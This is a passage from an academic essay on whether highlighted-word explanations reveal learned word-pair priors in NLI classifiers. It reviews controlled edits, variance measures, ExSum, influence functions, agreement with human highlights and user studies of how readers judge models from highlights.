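A better-controlled test keeps the word pair and changes the rest of the sentence, as in one of the edits that Kaushik and colleagues collected. The original premise, "A woman is cutting something with scissors", entails "A woman uses a tool". In the edited premise, she "is reading something about scissors", and the workers labelled the result a contradiction, though neutral would also have been defensible. Both versions contain "scissors" and "tool", so a classifier that still predicts entailment may be relying on those two words.

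Many of the other edits are unsuitable because they introduce new word-label pairs that the classifier could use instead. For example, when workers edited a premise to turn a contradiction into an entailment, the words they added most often included "sitting", "sleeping" and "eating".

Changing only the order of the words rules out new pairs completely. With the hypothesis "A man is running", the premise "A man who was sleeping is now jogging" is an entailment, and "A man who was jogging is now sleeping" is a contradiction. Both premises contain the same words, so they form the same pairs with the hypothesis. A classifier that only adds up weights for words and pairs must give both the same label. A network that labels them differently is using word order, but it may have learned only that "now jogging" goes with "running". Other wordings, such as "A man has woken up and gone jogging", would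 test for that.

The researcher should record both the prediction and the pair's score, preferably an interaction score. Suppose the researcher replaces the premise "A man is sleeping" with the jogging premise, which changes the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

| | Pair's score stays the same | Pair's score falls |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier still predicts contradiction | The pair outweighs the rest of the sentence | The classifier registers the change, but too weakly, or something else causes the error |
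| Classifier predicts entailment | Other words outweigh the pair | The sentence changes what the pair contributes |

The top left result points to a prior. In the bottom left result, the pair contributes as much as before and might determine the label in a sentence with weaker evidence against it, so the correct label does not show that the classifier interpreted the sentence well.

Scores and predictions also change for trivial reasons, so the test needs edits that leave the label alone, such as giving the sleeping man a blue shirt. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) included such a control in a test of BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. Changing "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X different from Y?" should reverse every answer, but only 23% of the answers changed. Rewording the question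 as "Is X and Y the same?" should change nothing, but it changed 10%, only 13 percentage points fewer than reversing the meaning did.

A network's prediction can also stay unchanged because the network tends to give similar sentences the same answer, which was the larger problem in the word-swap experiments. Making equally small edits to sentences without the suspect pair tests for this. If the network also misses the new labels there, the pair is not the cause.

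### Measuring how constant a score is

Edits test one sentence at a time. To measure how far scores depend on the word across a whole dataset, one can divide their variance into two parts. Let $S$ be the attribution score and $W$ the word that receives it. The law of total variance states that

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(\operatorname{E}[S \mid W]\bigr) + \operatorname{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(S \mid W)\bigr].$$

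The total variance of the scores is the sum of two terms, the variance of the words' average scores and the average variance of a word's scores around its own mean. The share due to word identity is the first term divided by the total. It is 1 if each word gets the same score in every sentence, and 0 if all words have the same average score.

Suppose one word gets scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in three sentences, and another gets −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Their means are 1 and 0, and the variance of these means is 0.25. The variance within each word is $(0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3$, or about 0.0067. The difference between the words therefore accounts for $0.25/0.2567$, or about 0.97, of the total variance. Someone who knew only the word could predict its score in any of these sentences to within 0.1.

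Word identity can explain a high share of the variance in scores even when the classifier makes no error. "Terrible" expresses disapproval in nearly every film review, so a classifier that read each review carefully would still give it similar scores. Rare words inflate the share. A word that occurs once has no variance around its own mean, and if many words occur three times each, the share will be about a third even when the scores are random.

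A low share does not rule out a learned prior either, especially in NLI. In the invented classifier with the pair prior, "sleeping" scores 1.445 when "running" is in the hypothesis and 0 when it is not. Suppose each happens in two of four examples, and that a second word always scores 0 in four examples of its own. The share due to word identity is only a third, although the classifier uses no context beyond the presence of the other word. Grouping the scores by word pair instead raises the share to 1. A test for word-pair priors should therefore group scores by pair and check whether the remaining variation follows the meaning of the sentence.

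Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2023), in *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks*, measured how much a word's importance score varies with context in a network trained on SNLI. Their attribution method learns to hide as many words as possible while keeping the network's output nearly the same, and a word's score is the probability that the method leaves it visible. For every word with at least 100 occurrences in the training data and 10 in the validation data, they subtracted its lowest score from its highest. The difference was large for many words, sometimes close to the maximum of 1, and they concluded that the scores depend strongly on context.

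This is evidence against the idea that a network gives each word a fixed score, but it is weaker than it looks. The researchers rescaled the scores so that every sentence has a lowest score of 0 and a highest of 1, so a word's score can change because other words' scores did. A word's range also depends only on its highest and lowest scores. A word that scored 0.9 in 99 sentences and 0 in one would have a range of 0.9, even though its score was almost always the same. Javorský and colleagues also designed the network to score each sentence in isolation, so their result has little bearing on how much a premise word's score depends on the hypothesis.

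Averages predict a word's score poorly in a related task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, took 500 examples that BERT had classified and set a range around each word's average LIME score. About 91% of the scores in those examples fell within the ranges, compared with 84% in new examples, where nearly a fifth of the words had no range because they had not occurred before. A word's score in this task depends on whether the other question contains a match for it, so an average over sentences should work badly.

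### Finding patterns across many explanations

People who look at highlights rarely calculate anything like this and instead generalise from a few examples. In Zhou and colleagues' opening example, a RoBERTa model correctly classifies a film review as positive, and the word "memorable" has a SHAP score of 0.48. A reader would naturally infer that the model gives high scores to strongly positive words. Their framework, ExSum, turns this inference into a checkable rule that every word at least as positive as "memorable" has a score between 0.48 and 1. It then describes the rule with three numbers.

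*Coverage* is the share of all words to which the rule applies, here 1.6%. *Validity* is the share of those words for which the rule is correct, here only 3.1%. *Sharpness* is one minus the share of all scores that would fall within the rule's range by chance. It is 99.8% here because scores that high are rare. Lowering the bottom of the range to −0.01 raises validity to 90.4% but reduces sharpness to 28.6%. With this wider range, the rule means little more than that strongly positive words seldom count against a positive review.

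Even careful rules had this problem. The researchers spent about three hours writing nine rules that together covered every word in the film reviews. On new reviews, the rules were valid 89.4% of the time, but random scores would have satisfied them about 74% of the time.

For a word-pair prior, a useful rule would describe the pair's interaction score, for example that the interaction between "sleeping" and "running" is at least 2.5. Its validity could then be calculated separately for premises in which the man is asleep and premises in which he has woken up. If validity were 95% in both groups, the pair's influence would not depend on whether he was asleep. If it fell to 20% in the second group, the classifier would be using the context. A single figure for all sentences would hide this difference, because premises in which the man is asleep are much more common.

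To use ExSum, somebody must first suspect a pattern. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) propose *aggregated input salience*, a method that can suggest what to look for. Their motivating question, from NLI, is whether a very high score for "not" in a contradiction means that the model always ignores the word's context. One example isn't enough to tell, so they record the five highest-scoring words of each text, with their scores, and use a program to group texts with similar words.

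The first test used film reviews with a planted cue of two tokens. One of three groups contained all 227 texts with the cue and no others. The second test used 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative. In one of five groups, 98% of the reviews contained numerical ratings, such as "3 out of 10", compared with about 10% of the whole sample. However, that group contained only half of all the reviews with ratings. Grouping the reviews by words weighted with PMI did not reveal the pattern, because numbers like 3 occur in both positive and negative reviews.

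To test whether certain words sway the classifier regardless of context, Ebert and colleagues inserted them at random places in 10,000 harmless Wikipedia comments. The ten words with the highest average scores in toxic comments raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 41 percentage points on average, and ten words chosen by PMI raised it by 31. These increases are good evidence that the words influence the classifier, but an insult added to a harmless comment may really make it toxic, so they are poor evidence of a mistake. BERT's misclassification of "dogs pee more than they poo" as toxic is a clearer case. The most similar highlights in the training data belonged to comments such as "i am going to pee on you!". The comment is a conflict case, and the highlighted word can be traced to the examples from which BERT probably learned the association.

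The method ignores word order and, as Ebert and colleagues acknowledge, cannot find patterns that depend on only one part of the input, such as the hypothesis. One could keep separate lists for premise and hypothesis, or group examples by their strongest interactions instead of their strongest words, but either change would create a new method that needed its own test with planted cues.

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

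If a prediction comes from the training data, it should be possible to find the examples responsible. Training the network again without each example in turn would do this, but it would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the result without retraining. Let $\theta$ be the network's internal numbers and $L$ its loss, a measure of error that is low when the network gives a label a high probability. The influence of training example $z_i$ on a prediction $\hat y$ is

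$$I(z_i) = \nabla_\theta L(\hat y)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_i),$$

where each $\nabla_\theta L$ is the list of slopes of the loss for one example, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive value means that removing the example should make the network less confident in its prediction. Roughly speaking, this happens when learning from the training example changes the network in the same direction as learning to make the prediction would.

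The theory behind influence functions strictly holds only for simpler models than BERT, so Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tested the method on BERT by retraining. They used 10,000 MultiNLI examples, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label, and 30 test examples from HANS. When they removed the 10% of training data with the highest influence on a prediction, BERT's confidence in that prediction fell by 11.6 points on average. Removing a random 10% changed it by 0.1 points.

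In one test example, BERT correctly predicted that "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" entails "The secretary encouraged the manager". The most influential training examples, such as "Inverse price caps" paired with "Inward caps on price", had nothing to do with managers or passive sentences. But like the test example, their premises and hypotheses shared many words, which suggests that BERT may have got the right answer from word overlap. Highlighting words in the test example would be unlikely to reveal this, because its premise and hypothesis share every content word.

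Han and colleagues also compared influence with word scores. In film reviews, training examples that contained the test review's highest-scoring word tended to be more influential. In NLI, examples that shared the highest-scoring word tended, if anything, to be less influential. They take this as a sign that word scores are unsuited to NLI. But the scores came from gradient times input, one of the two worst methods for BERT in the planted-cue experiments by Bastings and colleagues, so the problem may be that method and not word scores in general.

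For each HANS example, the researchers measured how much more word overlap there was in the training examples that most influenced the prediction, for or against it, than in the rest. The difference was as large when BERT predicted non-entailment as when it predicted entailment, and about five times as large as for ordinary MultiNLI examples. So BERT seems to have drawn on high-overlap examples even when it did not predict entailment, the answer that overlap favours. When the researchers added "not" to the hypotheses, the difference shrank to about a sixth of its size, and training examples with negation became more influential. They interpret this as competition between two learned associations.

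They caution that finding a pattern in the influential examples is necessary, but not sufficient, to conclude that the network exploited it. A network that uses word order correctly must also have learned to do so from sentences with shared words, and those sentences could be just as influential. Likewise, the 180 contradictions with "sleeping" and "running" would be influential whether the network had counted them or had learned from them what the words mean.

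An influential training example can be long, and someone still has to work out which part mattered. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore highlight words inside the influential training examples, a combination they call *training-feature attribution*. They tried it on 100 IMDB reviews with numerical ratings. Changing the ratings to extreme values that contradicted the reviews changed 38% of BERT's predictions, so the ratings did affect the model. Integrated gradients placed a number among the top five words in 78% of the reviews. For the combined methods, the figure ranged from 48% to 99%, depending on how they chose the training examples and the words.

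A test on 1,000 HANS examples measured how often the top word in the influential training examples occurred in both premise and hypothesis. The rate was 72% and 81% for two versions that select training examples by similarity, 38% and 40% for two versions based on estimated influence, and 17% for random choice. The high rates may be partly automatic, because HANS examples consist of shared words and the training examples most similar to them probably have many shared words too.

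The researchers also planted cues in film reviews, such as a neutral adjective that appeared only in positive training reviews, and asked nine graduate students to identify them from the explanations of ten misclassified reviews. The students found 47% of the cues with the combined method, 32% with integrated gradients and 4% with influential training examples alone. Nine students are too few to tell reliably whether the combined method is better than integrated gradients, but whole training examples alone evidently helped them little. Pezeshkpour and colleagues add that the procedure depends on having test examples in which the pattern causes problems, so it still requires conflict cases.

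### Reaching a verdict on "sleeping" and "running"

We can now apply these tests to the invented classifier. The hypothesis is always "A man is running". The class, the pair and "now jogging" make the same contributions as before, and other words contribute nothing.

| Premise | Correct label | Pair's contribution | Probability of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man is sleeping | contradiction | 2.890 | 0.90 |
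| A man who was jogging is now sleeping | contradiction | 2.890 | 0.90 |
| A man who was sleeping is now jogging | entailment | 2.890 | 0.67 |
| A man is now jogging | entailment | none | 0.10 |

The count table shows that the pair favours contradiction, and the classifier wrongly predicts contradiction for the third premise, which is a conflict case. The result for the last premise shows that the classifier can treat jogging as a kind of running. The second and third premises contain the same words but receive different probabilities, so the classifier's output depends on word order. But the pair contributes 2.890 in both, and without that contribution the classifier would no longer predict contradiction for the third. Together, these results justify calling that prediction prior-driven.

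In a real network, the researcher could not read off the 2.890 and would have to estimate it, using an interaction method that had already recovered a planted pair in the same kind of network. The researcher would also repeat the comparison with many other pairs and with many premises in which the sleeper has woken up. Removing the prior means retraining. Deleting the 180 contradictions might also keep the network from learning that sleeping rules out running, so it would be better to add examples in which the pair occurs with other labels because the sleeping is over, much as McCoy and colleagues added sentences with shared words that were not entailments. If the retrained network then labeled the jogging example an entailment and still labeled "A man is sleeping" a contradiction, the original error would have come from the weight the network gave the pair, not from a failure to learn what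 the words mean.

If the pair's score had instead fallen sharply whenever the premise put the sleeping in the past, the verdict would be wrong as well as the label. The researcher would then have to look for another cause of the wrong label, such as a general tendency to predict contradiction or a failure to connect "jogging" with "running" in longer sentences.

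## What readers conclude from highlighted words

The three views differ about readers as well as models. Those who blame the model expect people to spot its fault from the highlights, critics of word scores expect the highlights to mislead people, and defenders of learned associations expect them to mislead only readers who assume too much. Testing these predictions requires experiments with people, and few such experiments have used NLI.

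### Why a learned association looks like a reason

Someone asked to justify the label "contradiction" in the jogging example would probably mark "sleeping" and "running". A classifier that followed the training counts would give high scores to the same two words, because many of the words that SNLI's workers overused in contradictions were also good reasons to choose that label.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes how readers mistakenly interpret highlights as if a person had made them. A person marks words because their meaning in the text supports the answer. Highlights can be faithful but still *misaligned* when the model used the words differently from how the reader supposes. In the jogging example, the reader correctly learns which words mattered but wrongly concludes that the classifier compared what the man is doing in the two sentences.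 Readers' expectations also depend on the task. They might expect a spam filter to react to single words, but an NLI classifier to compare the sentences.

Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025), in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, reasoned that if a network has learned SNLI's biases, highlights that reflect its reasoning should look implausible to anyone who does not know about those biases. This is likely true of "for" and "to", which are associated with the neutral label although nobody would give them as a reason for it. It is wrong for "sleeping", because the word's meaning also suits its label, which is when a learned prior is most deceptive.

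Readers can also misjudge how much a highlighted word mattered. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed 100 people Wikipedia sentences with the words coloured by importance, and asked how important one word had been to a fact-checking model. The word's own colour had by far the clearest effect on the ratings, but its length, its capitalisation and the colours of its neighbours also mattered. In one of the two experiments, a strongly coloured "New" would make a moderately coloured "York" seem more important, whereas a strongly coloured but unrelated neighbour would make a word seem less important. The experiments did not cover pairs of sentences, where the words to compare are far apart.

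### Agreement with human highlights

Many studies score an explanation by its agreement with the words that people highlighted. Tongloy and colleagues tested how much this agreement proves. Their main model is a small transformer, the same type of network as BERT, designed so that optical or quantum hardware could run it. It uses only sums, products, squares and divisions by totals. With those totals held at their values for the input, a label's probability is a polynomial in the numbers that set how strongly each word enters the network. The word scores are the integrated gradients of this polynomial. They add up to $P - b$, where $P$ is the label's probability and $b$ is the share that the design gives each label without any information, about a third. The polynomial's degree is at most 200, so evaluating its slopes at 100 suitable points gives the scores exactly. In practice, their sum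 is off by at most $10^{-13}$. For an ordinary transformer, no fixed number of points guarantees exact scores.

Even exact scores may not describe the model well, because they are calculated for the polynomial with its totals held fixed, and removing a word would change those totals.

Tongloy and colleagues trained this model from scratch on e-SNLI, without word embeddings from other text. It classified 77.5% of the test examples correctly, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary transformer of the same size and 77.8% for a *bag of embeddings*. The bag of embeddings averages the embeddings of each sentence's words and compares the two averages, so word order has no effect on it. It cannot distinguish "A man who was sleeping is now jogging" from "A man who was jogging is now sleeping", and would give each word the same score in both. The transformers' accuracy is no evidence that they used word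 order, since the bag of embeddings did as well without it.

For 1,000 test pairs, the researchers then compared several word rankings with the human highlights. For a pair with $k$ highlighted words, agreement was the share of a ranking's top $k$ words that annotators had also highlighted. The last column gives the share of pairs in which deleting the top-ranked word changed the model's answer.

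| Ranking | Agreement | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Last token first, no model | 0.585 | 6–8% |
| Rarest content word of the hypothesis first, no model | 0.582 | 21–24% |
| Ordinary transformer, attention times gradient | 0.55 | 40% |
| Main model, exact evidence | 0.52 | 44% |
| Hypothesis tokens in random order, no model | 0.50 | 9–10% |
| Bag of embeddings, integrated gradients | 0.48 | 39% |
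| Ordinary transformer, integrated gradients | 0.47 | 31% |
| All tokens in random order | 0.35 | 5–6% |

Two word rankings that use no model agreed with people's highlights better than any ranking derived from a model. Tongloy and colleagues explain that annotators mostly marked rare words late in the hypothesis. The annotation rules probably contributed, since they barred annotators from marking words in the premise of neutral pairs and discouraged marking repeated words. The ranking with the highest agreement was also one of the worst guides to the models' answers, since deleting the last token changed an answer only slightly more often than deleting a random one.

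When integrated gradients were used to score the words, the scores for the bag of embeddings, which cannot use word order, matched human highlights as well as those for the ordinary transformer did. Agreement with human highlights therefore does not show that a model used word order.

Highlights can also hide how little the words contributed. The ordinary transformer already gives "neutral" a probability of 0.78 to 0.98 on an empty input, so when it predicts neutral for a real pair, word scores measured from that input can add up to at most 0.22.

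The models in this preprint are small and were trained on one dataset, and the agreement score for the bag of embeddings comes from a single training run. BERT, which was pretrained on a large body of text, labeled about 90% of SNLI correctly in the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues. A model like that may well use word order more, and its highlights may differ more from the bag's. However, the high scores for late and rare words come from the human highlights, not from any model. Any model scored this way on e-SNLI should have to beat 0.585, not 0.354.

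Nguyen and colleagues found something similar with a different rule that needs no trained classifier. It scores each word by how similar its embedding is to those of the words in the other sentence, ignoring common words such as "the". On e-SNLI's entailment examples, these scores matched the human highlights reasonably well, and better than a trained LSTM's attention did. Because the rule never predicts a label, this match can't be the result of reasoning about the label.

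A doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), also reports a tension between faithfulness and agreement with human annotations, particularly for explanations that link phrases. It adds that highlights can be highly faithful by the usual deletion tests and still be poor indicators of whether a model used the context it received. Such highlights may not help a reader who wants to know whether "now jogging" made a difference.

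### Training a model to attend to the same words as people

If people highlight the words that a model ought to use, training it to attend to those words should improve it. Several earlier studies, including one on NLI, reported such improvements. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, added a comparison that had been missing. They trained some models to attend to the human highlights and others to attend to the same number of randomly chosen words, avoiding the highlighted ones where possible. In both cases, training minimised

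$$L = L_c + \lambda L_r ,$$

where $L_c$ measures errors in the label, $L_r$ measures how far the attention departs from the chosen words, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Herrewijnen and colleagues trained BERT and a related network, DeBERTa, on film reviews, hate speech and stance detection (whether a text is for or against something). Training the networks' attention on words that people had highlighted helped, especially when there were only 100 or 200 training examples, but training it on random words often helped about as much. The researchers suspect that both kinds of attention training add noise that keeps the network from memorising its examples. They tested this by training networks on randomly shuffled labels, where memorising is the only way to do well. The ordinary networks soon began to fit those labels, but both kinds of attention training prevented this.

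The results were different for a strong planted cue. The researchers took 500 film reviews and altered a quarter, half or three quarters of them so that every sentence ended in an exclamation mark in positive reviews and a question mark in negative ones. With three quarters altered, an ordinary BERT scored an F1 of 0.55 on normal reviews. Training its attention towards human highlights raised this to as much as 0.83, while training it towards random words with the same version of $L_r$ gave 0.57. The random words never included the planted punctuation marks, so drawing attention away from the marks does not explain the difference. But BERT still used the cue, scoring only 0.01 on reviews with the punctuation reversed. DeBERTa's best result on such reviews rose from 0.05 to 0.45, although human highlights made no difference with another version of $L_r$.

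Herrewijnen and colleagues also computed SHAP scores, which, unlike the attention, did not move towards the human highlights. This suggests no detectable change in the words the networks relied on. SHAP may have missed a small change, and the experiments did not include NLI. Still, a developer could train a model to display human-looking attention while leaving its learned associations mostly in place.

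### What readers expect a model to answer

In psychology, *belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes its content instead of by its logic. For example, people more often reject a valid argument when one of its premises is plainly false. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, suspected that this tendency also affects how people read highlights. If a model usually gives sensible answers, people can predict its answers by working out the right ones themselves, without learning anything from the explanation.

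They tested this with reading comprehension, in which a model answers a question by selecting words from a passage. One of their BERT models was good at the task. They trained another to follow the absurd rule of finding the question's last word in the passage and giving it as the answer. Some tests added a sentence to the passage that was designed to mislead models but not people. Crowd workers predicted each model's answer and saw its actual answer after every attempt. The table leaves out each person's first 15 attempts. A prediction can count in both columns, since the model's answer may also be correct.

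| Model and highlights | Predicted the model's answer | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Absurd rule, no highlights | 16% | 48% |
| Absurd rule, gradient | 69% | 6% |
| Absurd rule, integrated gradients | 58% | 22% |
| Good model, no highlights | 45% | 46% |
| Good model, gradient | 79% | 81% |
| Good model, integrated gradients | 84% | 88% |
| Good model with misleading sentence, no highlights | 38% | 48% |
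| Good model with misleading sentence, gradient | 49% | 60% |
| Good model with misleading sentence, integrated gradients | 52% | 35% |

Without highlights, people never worked out the absurd rule, even after seeing the model's answers many times. Highlights helped them a great deal, which supports the view that a faithful explanation can expose a bad model. The benefit was smaller when a normally good model was given a misleading sentence, the condition closest to the jogging example. There, people who saw gradient highlights gave the correct answer more often than they gave the model's answer. These results may also overstate how much highlights help in general, because the answer in this task consists of words in the passage, which highlights can mark directly, while the label in NLI is not among the words shown.

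In a second experiment, people saw two models' highlights side by side and chose the model they thought would do better on new texts. With integrated gradients, they chose the good model over the absurd one 95% of the time. When the alternative was a smaller model that gave fairly sensible answers but scored about 20 points lower, they were right only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With plain gradients, they were right 85% of the time in the same comparison. In half of their comments on the integrated gradients, people complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues leave open whether those highlights were the more faithful ones, and think that an expert might have made better use of them.

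### Cues that the reader does not suspect

In both experiments, people judged models from their highlights, but the absurd rule was easy to recognise once it was visible in the highlights. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a cue that the user has no reason to suspect. They planted cues such as a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images for one class. They counted a model as relying on a cue only if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class.

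In their user study, 200 people rated how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw highlighted pixels from SmoothGrad, a gradient method that averages over noisy copies of the picture. Others saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user names. The rest saw either the most influential training examples or no explanation. The table gives the median ratings.

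| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw any type of explanation rated the faulty model 3, while those who saw none rated it 4, a statistically significant difference. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so people who saw explanations doubted the model without rejecting it. Only those who had both a warning and concept scores rated it 2. Influential training examples also lowered the rating of the sound model, so the lower rating they produced for the faulty model was not a sign that people had found the fault.

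*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, against the general conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a measure of this ability that works for every type of explanation. Such a score can show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but not whether people notice it.

Adebayo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other kinds of data. A cue could be easier to find in text than in an image, because a hypothesis has about eight words, all visible, and a reader can name each one, whereas a blur is harder to point to. It could also be harder to find, because a word like "sleeping" does not look out of place in an NLI example the way a tag does in a photograph of a dog. I therefore expect word-pair priors to be harder to detect than the tag, though no experiment here has tested this.

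Recent user studies with text classifiers have mostly measured things other than what readers conclude from highlighted words. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment by another group, Chen et al., in which non-experts classified short biographies with the help of a bag-of-words classifier. Seeing similar training examples improved their overall performance, but seeing highlighted words did not. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* repeated the task with AI models in place of the people. The models were so accurate without advice that explanations had little room to help, so this version of the task provides little evidence about how people rely on highlights.

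Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, studied a classifier that detects fake product reviews. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise a fake, then had a language model write explanations using those criteria, such as whether the review describes real experience with the product. In a test with 166 people, these explanations did better than highlighted words on understandability, satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness. The study did not measure whether people could tell when the classifier was wrong or had learned a shortcut. Naveed and colleagues observe that highlights in this task tend to reflect statistical associations that mean little to users. If so, users who find the highlights unconvincing may have noticed how the classifier actually works, and an explanation written to match their own reasoning could hide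 this from them.

### Readers who already suspect a cue

Defenders of highlights can reply that the suspicion does not have to come from the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm reliance on a visible cue if the user knows which cue to look for. They advise computing highlights for inputs that contain the suspected cue, and for the class that the cue favours. In the experiment by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, the students knew that they were looking for a planted cue and found about a third of the cues from integrated gradients alone.

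This reply is sound for a developer who can choose the test examples, but the user study only partly supports it. The warning did not lower the rating of the faulty model among people who saw highlighted pixels. The evidence for highlights comes mainly from computed comparisons of the highlighted area with the cue's position. The dog-breed models that relied on the text tag scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Models that did not rely on it scored between 0.73 and 0.81 when the tag was in the picture, so somebody who suspected the tag could easily have taken their highlights as confirmation that they relied on it.

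False confirmation is even easier to find for a word pair, because a classifier that interprets "A man is sleeping" correctly should highlight "sleeping" and "running" too. The reader would also need to see the highlights for a premise in which the man has woken up.
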